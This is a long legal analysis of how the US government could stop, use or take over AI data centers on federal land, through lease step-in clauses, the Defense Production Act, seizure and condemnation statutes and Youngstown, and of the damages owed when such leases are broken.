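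Federal leases can include a much blunter right. The National Park Service's *Lease template One Year or Less without improvements* (2025) lets the agency close the premises to protect public health or safety, and the lessee waives any claim for damages, even for losing the use of the property. That is tolerable in a short lease of an existing building. In a data center lease, the same clause could let an agency shut down the site over a dangerous training run without operating it or paying for the interruption, and lenders would almost certainly object.

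### What physical possession includes

If a lease included a broad step-in right and officials used it to take control of the whole site, they would have the land and the building. But much of what makes a cluster useful belongs to other companies or can be withdrawn over the network.

| Layer | Usual owner or controller | Can someone withdraw it remotely? | Could the government run the site without it? |
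|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Government | No | No |
| Building | Lessee | No | No |
| Power plant | Lessee or an energy company | Partly, through control systems or fuel supply | Yes, if the grid connection is large enough |
| Cooling | Lessee | Partly, through control systems | No |
| Chips | Developer, cloud company or financing company | The owner can usually shut them down or lock users out | Only with replacement chips |
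| Network | Cluster operator inside, telecom companies outside | Yes | It needs the internal network but not always the outside links |
| Cluster software | Developer, cloud company and suppliers | Yes | Yes, after installing a replacement |
| Encryption keys | Developer or cloud company | Yes, often within minutes | Yes for new work, but not for reading existing data |
| Model weights | Developer | Yes, by deleting them or withdrawing the keys | Yes, with another model |
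| Staff | Lessee, developer and suppliers | Their employers can tell them to stop | Only with qualified replacements |

A step-in right against the lessee normally gives the government only the rights the lessee had. If the lessee supplies space, power and cooling to a tenant that owns the servers, the lessee has no right to decide what those servers run, and the government would not gain that right by taking the lessee's place. To control the computing, the government would need an agreement with the tenant and with whoever owns the chips, or a statute that applies to them.

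**Power and cooling** are the easiest technical layers to take over, because the equipment is large, fixed in place and similar to what other industrial sites use. But a rack of current AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts and depends on liquid cooling, so it would overheat and shut down very quickly if a mistake stopped the coolant. The government would therefore want the existing operators to stay for at least the first few weeks.

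**Chips and software.** Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch, but the owner's administrators can still make a cluster temporarily useless from another city by turning off the servers, erasing their software and changing the passwords. Technicians on the site could usually reset the machines and install new software, much of which is freely available. Doing this for tens of thousands of chips and getting them to work together would probably take weeks, and longer without the original network plans. Recovery could become impossible if manufacturers built chips that needed regular authorization to keep working, as some AI governance researchers have proposed.

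Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable software can run the model. Developers normally encrypt stored copies of the weights and may keep the keys elsewhere. If a developer withdrew the keys, the government could not read the weights even if it held every disk on the campus.

**Staff.** The government can offer the engineers jobs but could not easily force them to accept, because courts generally do not order people to perform personal services. The government does have people with relevant skills at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers. They would need time to learn an unfamiliar system, and others would have to cover their usual work.

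### Stopping a training run

Stopping a training run is the easiest aim to achieve with physical control. A large run depends on thousands of chips constantly exchanging results, so officials could halt it by cutting the power or disconnecting the internal network, without passwords or help from the developer.

Using a step-in clause would not necessarily stop the developer's project. Hardware fails often in large clusters, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the other data needed to continue training. If the developer has a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere, it loses only the work done since that checkpoint and can resume at another site. The delay would depend mostly on how soon it could find enough chips, which might take months while computing is scarce. A company with several large campuses might move the training run much sooner.

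A government that wanted to end the training everywhere would therefore need an order binding the developer itself. Control of one site could still help enforce such an order, or delay the training while officials sought one.

An agency that only wants the machines turned off also doesn't need a full step-in right, because it has no need to operate them. The Park Service's closure wording would suit that agency better than the Treasury's clause.

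### Using the chips

Step-in clauses were designed to keep a service going when its operator cannot. If an agency buys computing from a company that can no longer pay its technicians, the agency could step in, pay them itself and keep the cluster running. If the chip owner and the software suppliers agreed, users might barely notice the change.

In a hostile takeover, by contrast, the owner could erase the software before officials reached the servers, and suppliers might refuse to help. If the government also had a legal right to the chips, it would probably get useful computing eventually, but too late for an emergency that lasted only days.

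An American agency could reduce the delay by signing agreements with the chip owner and the main suppliers before the facility opened. A contract form from the British Ministry of Defence (2011) shows one way to do this for intellectual property. When the main contractor wants to hire a new subcontractor, the ministry can hold up the hiring while it seeks a license directly from that subcontractor. The American agency could ask for similar licenses to a data center's control and cluster software.

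The Ministry of Defence form also lets the ministry order urgent changes to a service before the two sides have settled the full price. The company first gives an estimate, and once the ministry accepts it, the company generally has to start promptly. At a data center, a similar clause could require the operator to give an urgent government job priority over commercial work. That would probably be more useful than a step-in, because the people who already run the cluster would keep running it. The arrangement would still require the chip owner's agreement, and a commercial tenant would want compensation for the computing it lost.

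### Obtaining the model

The government would not need a whole campus to keep a copy of a model, because the weights take up little space. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has 2 terabytes of weights, which fit on a single ordinary server drive.

The difficulty is getting a readable copy of the weights. The chips need the weights in usable form while the model is running, so someone who controlled the live machines might be able to extract them. Some recent chips make this harder by encrypting data in memory as well as on disk. The developer could also stop the model and withdraw the keys as soon as it learned of the takeover, and the Treasury's clause requires written notice, which would give the developer a warning.

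The clause also gives the authority no right to copy a tenant's data or keep it afterwards. A model's weights are probably the developer's trade secret, and the developer may not have signed the contract that contains the step-in right. An agency that expected to need a model in an emergency would do better to negotiate in advance with the developer for a copy.

A classified site could be an exception. J News Network reports that the isolated campuses the Army prefers at its nine new bases would follow ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for secure rooms. A developer might be unable to reach its machines there from outside. The staff would need security clearances, and the government might hold some of the encryption keys. If the developer had installed a copy of its model for government users, a step-in could leave that copy running under government control. For the same reasons,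 a developer would probably prefer to train its main commercial models elsewhere.

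## Taking over a facility under emergency and condemnation statutes

If a lease contains no step-in right and the lessee has kept to the terms, the government needs statutory authority to take control of a data center. Congress wrote the available statutes for factories, radio stations and land, so it is uncertain how well they fit a building full of AI chips.

| Law | Trigger | Who acts | What it allows |
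|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The President considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defense | The President, mostly through the Commerce Department | Putting defense orders first, compelling companies to accept them, and allocating materials, services and facilities |
| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | A company refuses or fails to fill a qualifying defense order, in war or peace | The President, through any agency | Taking possession of the company's plant and running it |
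| Mobilization provision of title 10 | A company refuses a defense order when the country is at war or war is imminent | The President, through the Secretary of Defense | Taking possession of a plant that can make arms or necessary military supplies |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The President proclaims a war or threat of war | The President | Closing, using or controlling wire communication facilities |
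| Declaration of Taking Act | Another law already lets the agency acquire the property | The agency, through a federal court | Taking ownership of land and buildings at once |

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to direct private industry towards the Korean War effort. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, the law professor Farber (2026) remarks that a truly socialist president would do well to read the act carefully.

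Under Title I, the President can require a company to accept a defense order it is capable of filling, and to fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Willful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A large AI company could easily afford the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

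Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that agencies routinely use the priority power, including for software and IT services. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that officials had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminum and copper. The government also used the allocation power to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

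Recent uses of the DPA involve other titles and much less compulsion. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes a plan to give refineries up to $150 million. Roque's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to use the Act's voluntary agreements so that its suppliers can work together on shortages.

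Title II of the original Defense Production Act (DPA) let the government requisition private property. Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Officials can still use the DPA to direct how a company uses its facility, but they would need another law to take the facility.

Most of what remains of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. The latest extension was probably part of the funding law that took effect when it was signed on September 2, 2026 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). A draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry from September 30 to December 11, when the funding also runs out. The House's *Amendment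 to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would continue the funding until March 19, 2027, and a bill of this kind could also extend the Act again.

A longer renewal might come with new limits. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, a President who wanted a company's computing capacity would probably have to declare an emergency about AI or tie the order to an existing one.

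If the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed, the Pentagon could still issue priority orders. During an earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, the United States fought the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an order that relied on the plant-seizure statutes, which also give defense orders priority. The DPA section that protects a company from damages when it fails to supply other customers because it is obeying a DPA order would also survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few sections that never expire.

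### Computing as a material, service or facility

In 2003 Congress expanded the DPA's definition of national defense to cover protecting critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. Partly on this basis, Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that the President could use the Act to buy AI chips for a government cloud and have the government's orders filled first. This argument applies better to an order to Nvidia for new chips than to an order for time on a cluster that someone already uses.

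An existing data center fits the Defense Production Act's definitions fairly well. The Act defines services to include work needed for national defense programs, which would cover running a military model on a commercial cluster. It defines facilities to include nearly all buildings and the services related to their use, but excludes farms, churches and private homes. The government would therefore have a good case for ordering computing time, or space and power for its own servers.

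Each company at the site could face a different order because each sells something different. A lessee like SB Energy supplies space, power and cooling, a cloud company supplies computing, and a frontier developer may sell only access to its finished models and keep the computing for itself. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally refuse an order for a service it doesn't perform, or for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept defense orders up to the amount or share it sold.

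A developer that trains its own models on 95 percent of a cluster and rents the other 5 percent to outsiders would probably have to accept government orders for about 5 percent of the capacity. A cloud company that rents out its whole cluster would have to accept orders for all of it. However, the Commerce Department can override these grounds for refusal, and a developer would then have to argue that the statute itself doesn't allow the order.

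Title I requires the President to make two findings before the government controls the *general distribution* of a material in the civilian marketplace: that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Dodge and the Congressional Research Service both describe these findings as conditions for using Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on general distribution. An order for part of one cluster's time would probably not need them, but a plan to ration AI chips among all American developers would.

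A priority order would give the government computing capacity much sooner than a hostile takeover of the site would. But the government has to order a good or service, so a priority order is an awkward way to stop a training run. An agency could order a cluster's entire capacity to displace the run, but a court might ask whether the agency had any defense use for so much computing.

The allocation power is better suited to stopping a training run. The Commerce Department's rules allow directives that require a company to refrain from an activity, and the government limited civilian uses of metals in this way during the Korean War. The government could try to forbid using a cluster for training above a certain size. No court appears to have considered such an order. The government would have to explain how forbidding the work promotes national defense under a law whose main purpose is to increase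 production.

### Compelled access to AI models

Much of the recent legal debate is about AI models rather than facilities. It intensified in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the AI company Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Lawfare reported that the Pentagon had apparently dropped the threat within days.

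Rozenshtein separates two demands the government might make of a developer: to supply the existing model without the contract terms that restrict its use, or to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks.

On the first demand, the government would argue that the model is the same product whatever the contract allows, since its weights don't change. It could also rely on the President's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The developer would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. The Commerce Department's rules help the developer, because they normally let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation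 power arguably favors the government.

Retraining looks much more like a demand for a new product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have maintained that the government can force a company to accept contracts for things it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress had meant this, it should have said so clearly in the law, and it didn't. Courts have also become wary of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a "critical technology item", which might describe retraining.

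Rozenshtein compares forcing a developer to retrain a model to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not given the courts that authority. The government would have a stronger position under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which expressly allows compulsion. But the developer could argue that training choices are expression and that forced retraining violates the First Amendment. The courts have not settled that question.

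A demand for a copy of the weights would fall between these two. The weights already exist, so the developer would have nothing to build. But a developer that sells access only over the internet doesn't supply weights to anyone, and could refuse on that ground unless the Commerce Department overrode it. A developer that had already installed a copy on a classified government system would find this argument harder to make.

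The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act's power to gather information to require AI companies to report on their training and safety tests. That makes it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but it leaves open how much the government can compel a company to do.

### Possession of plants that refuse defense orders

Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, which Congress passed in 1948, goes further than the DPA by letting the government take over a plant. The President first places an order for articles or materials whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses to fill the order, fails to give it priority or won't supply the goods at a reasonable price, the President can take immediate possession of the company's "plant, mine, or other facility" and have an agency run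 it. The statute doesn't require a war or declared emergency, and the owner is entitled to a fair rent.

The related provision of title 10, long numbered section 2538, applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. It covers plants that can manufacture arms or necessary supplies for the armed forces, including plants that the government could readily convert to do so.

A data center is clearly a facility, but it is much less clear that it produces "articles or materials". It produces model weights and answers to users' questions, which are data. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute means material things and excludes digital files sent over the internet. A court could read section 18 differently, but the government would be asking it to read the 1948 phrase more broadly than the appeals court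 read "articles" in 2015. Title 10 looks even less promising for the government because it refers to manufacturing.

The government's best precedent is the Army's seizure, on President Roosevelt's order in December 1944, of facilities belonging to Montgomery Ward, a large retailer that had defied the government in labor disputes. The statute covered plants and facilities equipped for the manufacture, production or mining of articles useful to the war effort. A district judge held that it didn't reach Montgomery Ward, because a retailer distributes goods rather than producing them. The appeals court reversed in 1945, reading "production" to include distribution. The Army then returned the property, and the Supreme Court set the case aside as moot, so the appeals court's ruling is not binding, but it shows how generously a court might read such a statute during a major war.

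Even on the government's reading, the seizure would reach only the facility of the company that refused the order. If OpenAI refused an order in Ohio, the government would struggle to justify taking SB Energy's building, because SB Energy would not have refused anything. The government would need to send a separate order to each company whose property it wanted, and the chip owner or the lessee could keep its property by complying.

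The government took over dozens of plants during the Second World War, mostly because of labor disputes, but it does not appear to have seized any under section 18. The provision probably matters more as a reason for companies to accept defense orders than as a way to take over a data center.

### Communications facilities in war

Section 706 of the Communications Act originally gave the President power over radio. In January 1942, Congress extended it to facilities for wire communication, which include cable links. Once the President has proclaimed a war or threat of war involving the United States, he can order such a facility closed, order its equipment removed or let a government department control it, with compensation to the owner. These powers end no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end them sooner.

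The Act defines wire communication as sending signals of any kind by wire or cable, including the equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". Read literally, this definition could cover a data center, since the chips in a cluster exchange signals over cables. The government might claim the right to disconnect the cluster's internal network, which would halt a training run.

Section 706 is better read more narrowly, because the definition covers facilities that are incidental to transmission, while in a data center that trains models the transmission is incidental to the computing. If every cable between two computers made a building a communications facility, section 706 would cover almost every modern office and factory. A court would probably want clearer evidence that Congress meant to let the government take over so much of the economy through a law about telephones, telegraphs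 and radio.

The government could much more easily order a telecom company to cut the fiber links that connect the campus to the outside world. The developer's customers would then lose access to any model running there. A training run might continue for a while inside the building, but the developer's researchers could no longer supervise it from elsewhere or copy its latest checkpoint to another site.

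### Condemnation with immediate possession

Condemnation is the ordinary way for a government to take private property for public use. The Declaration of Taking Act of 1931 makes it fast. A federal agency files a condemnation suit in federal district court, along with a signed declaration that describes the property, the public use and the agency's estimate of the property's value. It then deposits the estimated value with the court. Ownership passes to the government at that moment, and the judge sets a date for the owner to hand over the property. The owner can dispute whether the taking is lawful, but any argument over the price takes place after the government owns the property.

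The government can use this procedure even where it already owns the land, because the lessee's rights are a separate property interest that it can take. In *United States v. 93.970 Acres of Land* (1959), the government had leased an airfield in Illinois to a private company, which refused to leave when the government tried to revoke the lease. The government filed a condemnation suit to get possession but still argued that it had validly revoked the lease, and the Supreme Court allowed it to do both. An agency in a dispute over a data center lease could do the same and get possession while the court decided whether the lease had already ended. The government could also condemn the private land next to the Portsmouth plant, where it has no lease to rely on.

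An agency can also take property temporarily. The military often did this during the Second World War, and the leading cases on compensation arose from those takings.

Condemnation has serious limits at a data center. The Act covers only the mechanics of a taking, so the agency needs authority from another law. Military departments generally cannot acquire real property without express authorization from Congress. The head of the agency must also believe that the final award will probably stay within any limit Congress has set on the price. For a building worth billions of dollars, the government would therefore almost certainly have to ask Congress first, which would give the developer time to move its work.

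The Act also applies to land and interests in land, so it would cover the lessee's leasehold, the building and its fixtures, but probably not the servers. Congress could authorize condemning personal property as well, and would need to if the government wanted a working cluster. Otherwise the government would acquire the building, but the owner of the chips could ask for them back.

### *Youngstown* and seizure without a statute

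If none of these laws fits, a President might claim the power to seize a data center under the Constitution alone. President Truman tried this with the steel industry during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union had called a national strike for April 9, 1952, and Truman feared that it would cut off supplies of weapons. On April 8, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf.

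Truman had other options, since Section 18 was already law and Title II of the DPA had not yet expired. The government admitted it had not met the conditions of either statute and called one of the DPA procedures "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither supported the seizure. Being commander in chief did not allow Truman to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving the President the power to seize property in labor disputes.

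Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. **Congress has authorized the action**, expressly or by implication. The President's power is then at its greatest.
2. **Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it.** This is a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
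3. **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The President can then rely only on powers that Congress cannot take away, and his claim is at its weakest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had not followed them.

Seizing a data center without statutory authority would probably fall into the third category in Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* (1952) concurrence, which covers presidential actions that conflict with the will of Congress. Congress has set conditions for taking over defense plants and wartime communications facilities, and a President who could not meet them would be in much the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills. Congress also let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire the year after *Youngstown*. The government could answer that letting a power lapse is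 different from forbidding its use, and that Congress has never considered the seizure of AI clusters. That would place the case in Jackson's second category, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld President Carter's agreement to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran although no statute specifically authorized it, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Congress has no comparable history of accepting the seizure of computers.

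Title I of the DPA is much better authority for telling a company which work to do than for seizing its building. A careful government lawyer would try to fit the seizure into the first category by citing the title's power to allocate facilities. But if that power included taking possession of a building, Congress would have had little reason to write a separate title on requisition.

*Youngstown* also shows how quickly courts can act. A district judge ordered the government to return the mills about three weeks after Truman took them. A higher court put that order on hold, but the Supreme Court decided the case within eight weeks of the seizure. A developer could ask for the same kind of order, which a company generally can't get if its only complaint is a broken contract.

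### What owning the land adds

Federal ownership of the land makes a takeover physically easier. At a data center on a military base, the government already controls the gates, has its own police nearby and may know the building well from inspections. It may also have a contract right, such as a step-in clause, that it could use without relying on these statutes.

The government's ownership of the land does not give the President a general power to take what stands on it. An agency can act as landlord only with the authority Congress has delegated, and once it signs a lease, the lessee's rights are private property. Chips owned by a tenant of the facility who has never dealt with the government are also private property. Truman's lawyers would not have had a much better case for seizing the steel mills if the mills had stood on land leased from the Army, unless the leases had let the Army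 take them over.

The government might cite *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Supreme Court upheld President Taft's decision to close millions of acres of public land to private oil claims, even though no statute clearly authorized it. The Court relied on a long history of similar orders that Congress had accepted. But the claimants had staked their claims after Taft's order. The decision therefore supports an agency that stops offering land for data centers, but gives little support to one that wants to take over what a lessee has built on land it already leased.

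Ownership could matter more in deciding which court hears the dispute. If officials took over a data center on a base, the government would probably argue that it was only exercising its rights under the lease, and that the company had an ordinary contract claim that belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The company would argue that officials had seized its property without legal authority, and ask a district court to order them out. If the courts agreed with the government, officials could keep control of the site while the company sued for money.

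## What is owed when the government breaks the agreement

If the government ends a lease in a way the lease allows, it has not breached the lease and owes only what the lease provides. On military land, that could mean no payment for the building.

The U.S. Air Force's *Granting Temporary Use of Air Force Real Property* (2018), an instruction for officials who lease out land, covers buildings that a departing lessee fails to remove. Officials are to "take title to" the buildings but "not pay for the improvements", or to clear the site and bill the lessee. A company whose lease let the Air Force revoke at will could lose a billion-dollar data center without compensation or be billed for its demolition.

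Courts enforce terms like these. In *Lee's Ford Dock, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2017), a Kentucky marina operator had leased land and water on a dammed lake from the Army Corps of Engineers. The lease let the Corps change the water level "in any manner whatsoever" and ruled out claims for damages. The Corps began lowering the lake in 2007 because the dam was at risk of failing, and did not restore it until 2014. The operator asked for $4 million and lost. The National Park Service's 2026 template has a broader waiver, which covers any loss caused when the government exercises its rights under the lease.

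Other federal agreements promise compensation for the buildings but leave the amount vague. *The Sweetwater, A Wilderness Lodge LLC v. United States* (2006) concerned a Forest Service permit for a lodge near Yellowstone, and one issue was the "equitable consideration" due when such a permit ends. The operator had agreed in 1995 to buy the lodge and cabins for $287,000. Rebuilding them would have cost slightly more than $2 million at 2005 prices. A data center lease that promised a fair payment without a formula would invite the same dispute over much larger sums.

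### The British formula for voluntary termination

British public contracts of the PF2 type let the authority end the contract whenever it likes, but at a price that repays the lenders and compensates the investors. Transport Scotland's contract for the Aberdeen bypass, a road that a private company financed and built, uses this kind of formula:

*Payment = outstanding senior debt + redundancy and subcontract costs + value of the investors' stake*

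Senior debt is the borrowing the company must repay first. The investors' stake appears to mean what their shares and loans would have sold for on the open market. Under other contracts, investors receive enough to give them the return they originally expected, according to PPP Certification, a training guide to public-private partnerships.

The Scottish contract sets the same payment whether the authority leaves voluntarily or defaults, so the authority can't save money by defaulting. *Contract termination and Direct Agreements*, guidance from the UK's infrastructure agency, NISTA, warns that voluntary termination usually costs the public side more than the other ways of ending a contract and is rarely good value.

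No federal land lease with a comparable schedule of termination payments appears to be public. IJGlobal's *Picking through PPPs' termination for convenience provisions* (2014) describes termination for convenience as a fairly standard part of North American public-private partnerships. But in many of those deals, a public authority is paying for a road or hospital it expects to keep. A federal landlord that buys no computing has less reason to promise to repay a data center's debts, and the Antideficiency Act makes an open-ended promise difficult.

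### Three ways to measure the loss after a breach

If the government ends a lease that it had no right to end, the law that applies is mostly the ordinary law of contracts between private parties. A court can measure what the company is owed in three ways:

- **Expectation damages** put the company where it would have been if the government had kept its promise, which includes lost profits.
- **Reliance damages** repay what the company spent because it relied on the promise.
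- **Restitution** returns what the company gave the government.

Suppose a lessee spends $3 billion on a data center, including $100 million that it pays the government up front for a 50-year lease. Five years into the lease, the government wrongfully ends it. By then the lessee has earned $800 million after running costs and still owes its lenders $2.2 billion. The income it expected from the remaining years, after costs, has a present value of $3.8 billion. Canceling its supply contracts costs $100 million, and it can sell its removable equipment for $500 million.

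| Basis of payment | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful revocation, no payment clause | – | Nothing, and the lessee may have to pay for removal |
| PF2-style formula | $2.2 billion debt + $0.1 billion canceled contracts + $1.6 billion investors' stake | $3.9 billion, and the government keeps the equipment |
| Expectation | $3.8 billion + $0.1 billion − $0.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Reliance | $3.0 billion + $0.1 billion − $0.8 billion − $0.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
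| Restitution of the up-front payment | $100 million × 45/50 | $90 million |

*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is the leading case on the government's liability for breaking its promises. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting item called goodwill towards the capital they had to hold. In 1989 Congress changed the capital rules, and regulators seized two of the three institutions in the case. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the rules, but that the government had to pay damages because it had taken on the risk of such a change in its contracts.

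The choice of measure can greatly change the award, as it did for Glendale Federal, the third institution. A trial judge awarded Glendale about $909 million, more than half of it as restitution. The appeals court rejected the restitution as too speculative, and Glendale ended up with about $381 million in reliance damages.

Restitution works better when the company has paid the government a definite sum. In 1981 two oil companies paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina. The leases incorporated a law that required the Interior Department to approve a satisfactory exploration plan within 30 days. In August 1990 a new law barred any approval for at least 13 months. The department told the state's governor that the companies' plan "fully complies with the law" but that the department could not approve it.

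In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered a refund by a vote of 8–1. The government argued that the companies had lost nothing, because North Carolina's objections would have stopped the drilling anyway. Justice Breyer answered that someone who pays for a lottery ticket and never receives it can get the money back, whether or not the ticket would have won. Justice Stevens, dissenting, would have awarded at most damages for the delay. On remand, the government tried to deduct the leases' fall in value, but the Federal Circuit upheld refunds of about $78.2 million to each company. In *Amber Resources Co. v. United States* (2008), the same court upheld refunds of about $1.1 billion for leases off California.

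A refund made the oil companies nearly whole because most of their money had gone to the government. A data center lessee spends nearly all its money on construction, so a refund of its rent would return little of what it spent. But restitution covers any benefit the lessee has given the government. If the government kept the building, the lessee could argue that the benefit included the building's value. The government would have a good reply if the lease used the Park Service's wording, which gives the government title to improvements from the start.

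### Lost profits over a long lease

A company that wants lost profits must show that the breach caused the loss, that the government could have foreseen the loss when it signed, and that the amount is reasonably certain. The last requirement is the hardest to meet in a 50-year lease.

Another savings institution, Anchor Savings Bank, proved its lost profits. The 1989 law had forced it to sell businesses to raise capital, including a mortgage company that then did very well under its new owner. The Court of Federal Claims awarded about $356 million, and the appeals court upheld lost profits in 2010. The judges could look at the mortgage company's actual results instead of guessing how it might have performed.

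A data center with a signed tenant would also have good evidence of lost profits. If a company like OpenAI had agreed to rent the building for 20 years at a set price, a court could subtract the running costs from the rent and discount the result for the risk that the tenant might fail. The following 30 years would be much harder to value, because nobody knows what a 2026 data center will earn in 2050, or whether anyone will want one. At the nine bases the Army offered in November 2026, the lease runs for only 25 years, and profits from an extension the Army had not yet granted would probably be too speculative to recover.

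The lessee's claim would be weakest if the government ended the lease before construction. The lessee could still seek reliance damages for its design work, permits and deposits on transformers.

Courts also tend to reject claims for lost profits from separate dealings with other people as too remote. Lost rent from a data center should still be recoverable, because earning that rent is the whole purpose of the lease. Lost profits on a model that a tenant planned to train in the building probably would not be recoverable.

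The government could try to shorten the period of loss by pointing to a date when it could have lawfully ended the lease. If the lease let it revoke on a year's notice, it might offer one year's profit. In *Moreland Corporation v. United States* (2007), where an agency had wrongly ended the lease on a building it was renting, the Court of Federal Claims did not let a termination for convenience clause limit the damages. The court also found bad faith, so the case is less useful to a lessee whose landlord made an honest mistake.

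### When a new law causes the breach

Under the **sovereign acts doctrine**, the government isn't liable as a contracting party for its public and general acts as a sovereign. The standard example is a wartime rail embargo that delays a shipment the government had promised to a buyer. Because the embargo affects every shipper, the buyer is in the same position as if the seller had been a private company.

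Under Justice Souter's lead opinion in *Winstar*, the government can't use this defense when a substantial part of a law's effect is to release the government from its own contracts. Even if the law passes that test, the government must show that both sides had assumed no such law would be enacted. Souter wrote for only a plurality on this point, so the exact test remains somewhat uncertain. The defense wasn't at issue in the Supreme Court's *Mobil Oil* decision because the government had stopped arguing it by then.

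The outcome for a data center would depend on whom the law affected:

- If Congress banned training above a certain size everywhere in the country, the government would probably owe the lessee nothing. The law would apply equally to data centers on private land, and the lessee would still have its lease and could run other work.
- If Congress canceled all AI leases on military bases, the defense would probably fail, because the law would operate almost entirely on the government's own contracts.
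- A ban on large data centers within ten miles of any military base would be harder to classify. A court would probably ask how many of the affected sites were on private land, and whether Congress was mainly trying to get out of its leases.

The lessee could add that everyone in 2026 expected more regulation of AI. If the government knew this and still gave up its right to revoke, it arguably accepted the risk.

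The lease's wording may settle the matter before a court reaches the doctrine. The oil leases in *Mobil Oil* were subject to existing law and only some future regulations, so their terms did not cover the 1990 law. The National Park Service's lease template binds the lessee to "all present and future law". Under that clause, a lessee would struggle to argue that a new limit on AI training was a breach, but it would have a better case against a law that canceled the lease itself. The Court observed in *Mobil Oil* that the companies would have paid $156 million for "next to nothing" if there were no limit on the new requirements the government could impose.

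Under the **unmistakability doctrine**, a court will not find that the government has given up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax or regulate, unless the contract makes this unmistakably clear. In *Winstar* the government argued that it had never clearly promised not to change the capital rules. Souter answered that the doctrine didn't apply, because a damages award would leave Congress free to regulate as it wished. Justice Scalia thought that the doctrine applied but that the contracts were clear enough to satisfy it.

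An ordinary promise not to revoke a data center lease for 50 years would probably be enforceable under either view. A clause promising that future AI laws would not apply on the site would be very hard to enforce. A claim for damages equal to a new tax on computing might also be very hard to enforce, since paying it would in effect exempt the company from the tax.

### When the official had no authority to sign

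The government can also argue that it never made a binding contract, because the official who signed had no authority to do so.

In *Springfield Parcel C* (2015), the Court of Federal Claims declared a lease void because it lacked the appropriations that a federal statute required (National Law Review, 2025). The government was the tenant in that case, so it needed money from Congress to pay the rent. A military department that leases out its own land receives rent, so the same defect would not ordinarily arise. But a clause promising the lessee a large payment on termination could have that defect. A court might then strike out the clause and leave the rest of the lease in force, which would hurt a lender that had agreed to a revocation right only because of the payment.

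The defense would also be stronger soon after signing. If the department had accepted rent for years, approved the building plans and acknowledged the mortgage, the lessee could argue that senior officials with authority had ratified the lease. If the lease were still void, the lessee might recover the value of what the government had kept, but it would probably lose its future profits.

### Which court, and what it can order

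The Tucker Act lets companies sue the United States for breach of contract and sends claims above $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. That court usually can't order an agency to honor a lease, so a company that wins may receive billions of dollars while the government keeps the site.

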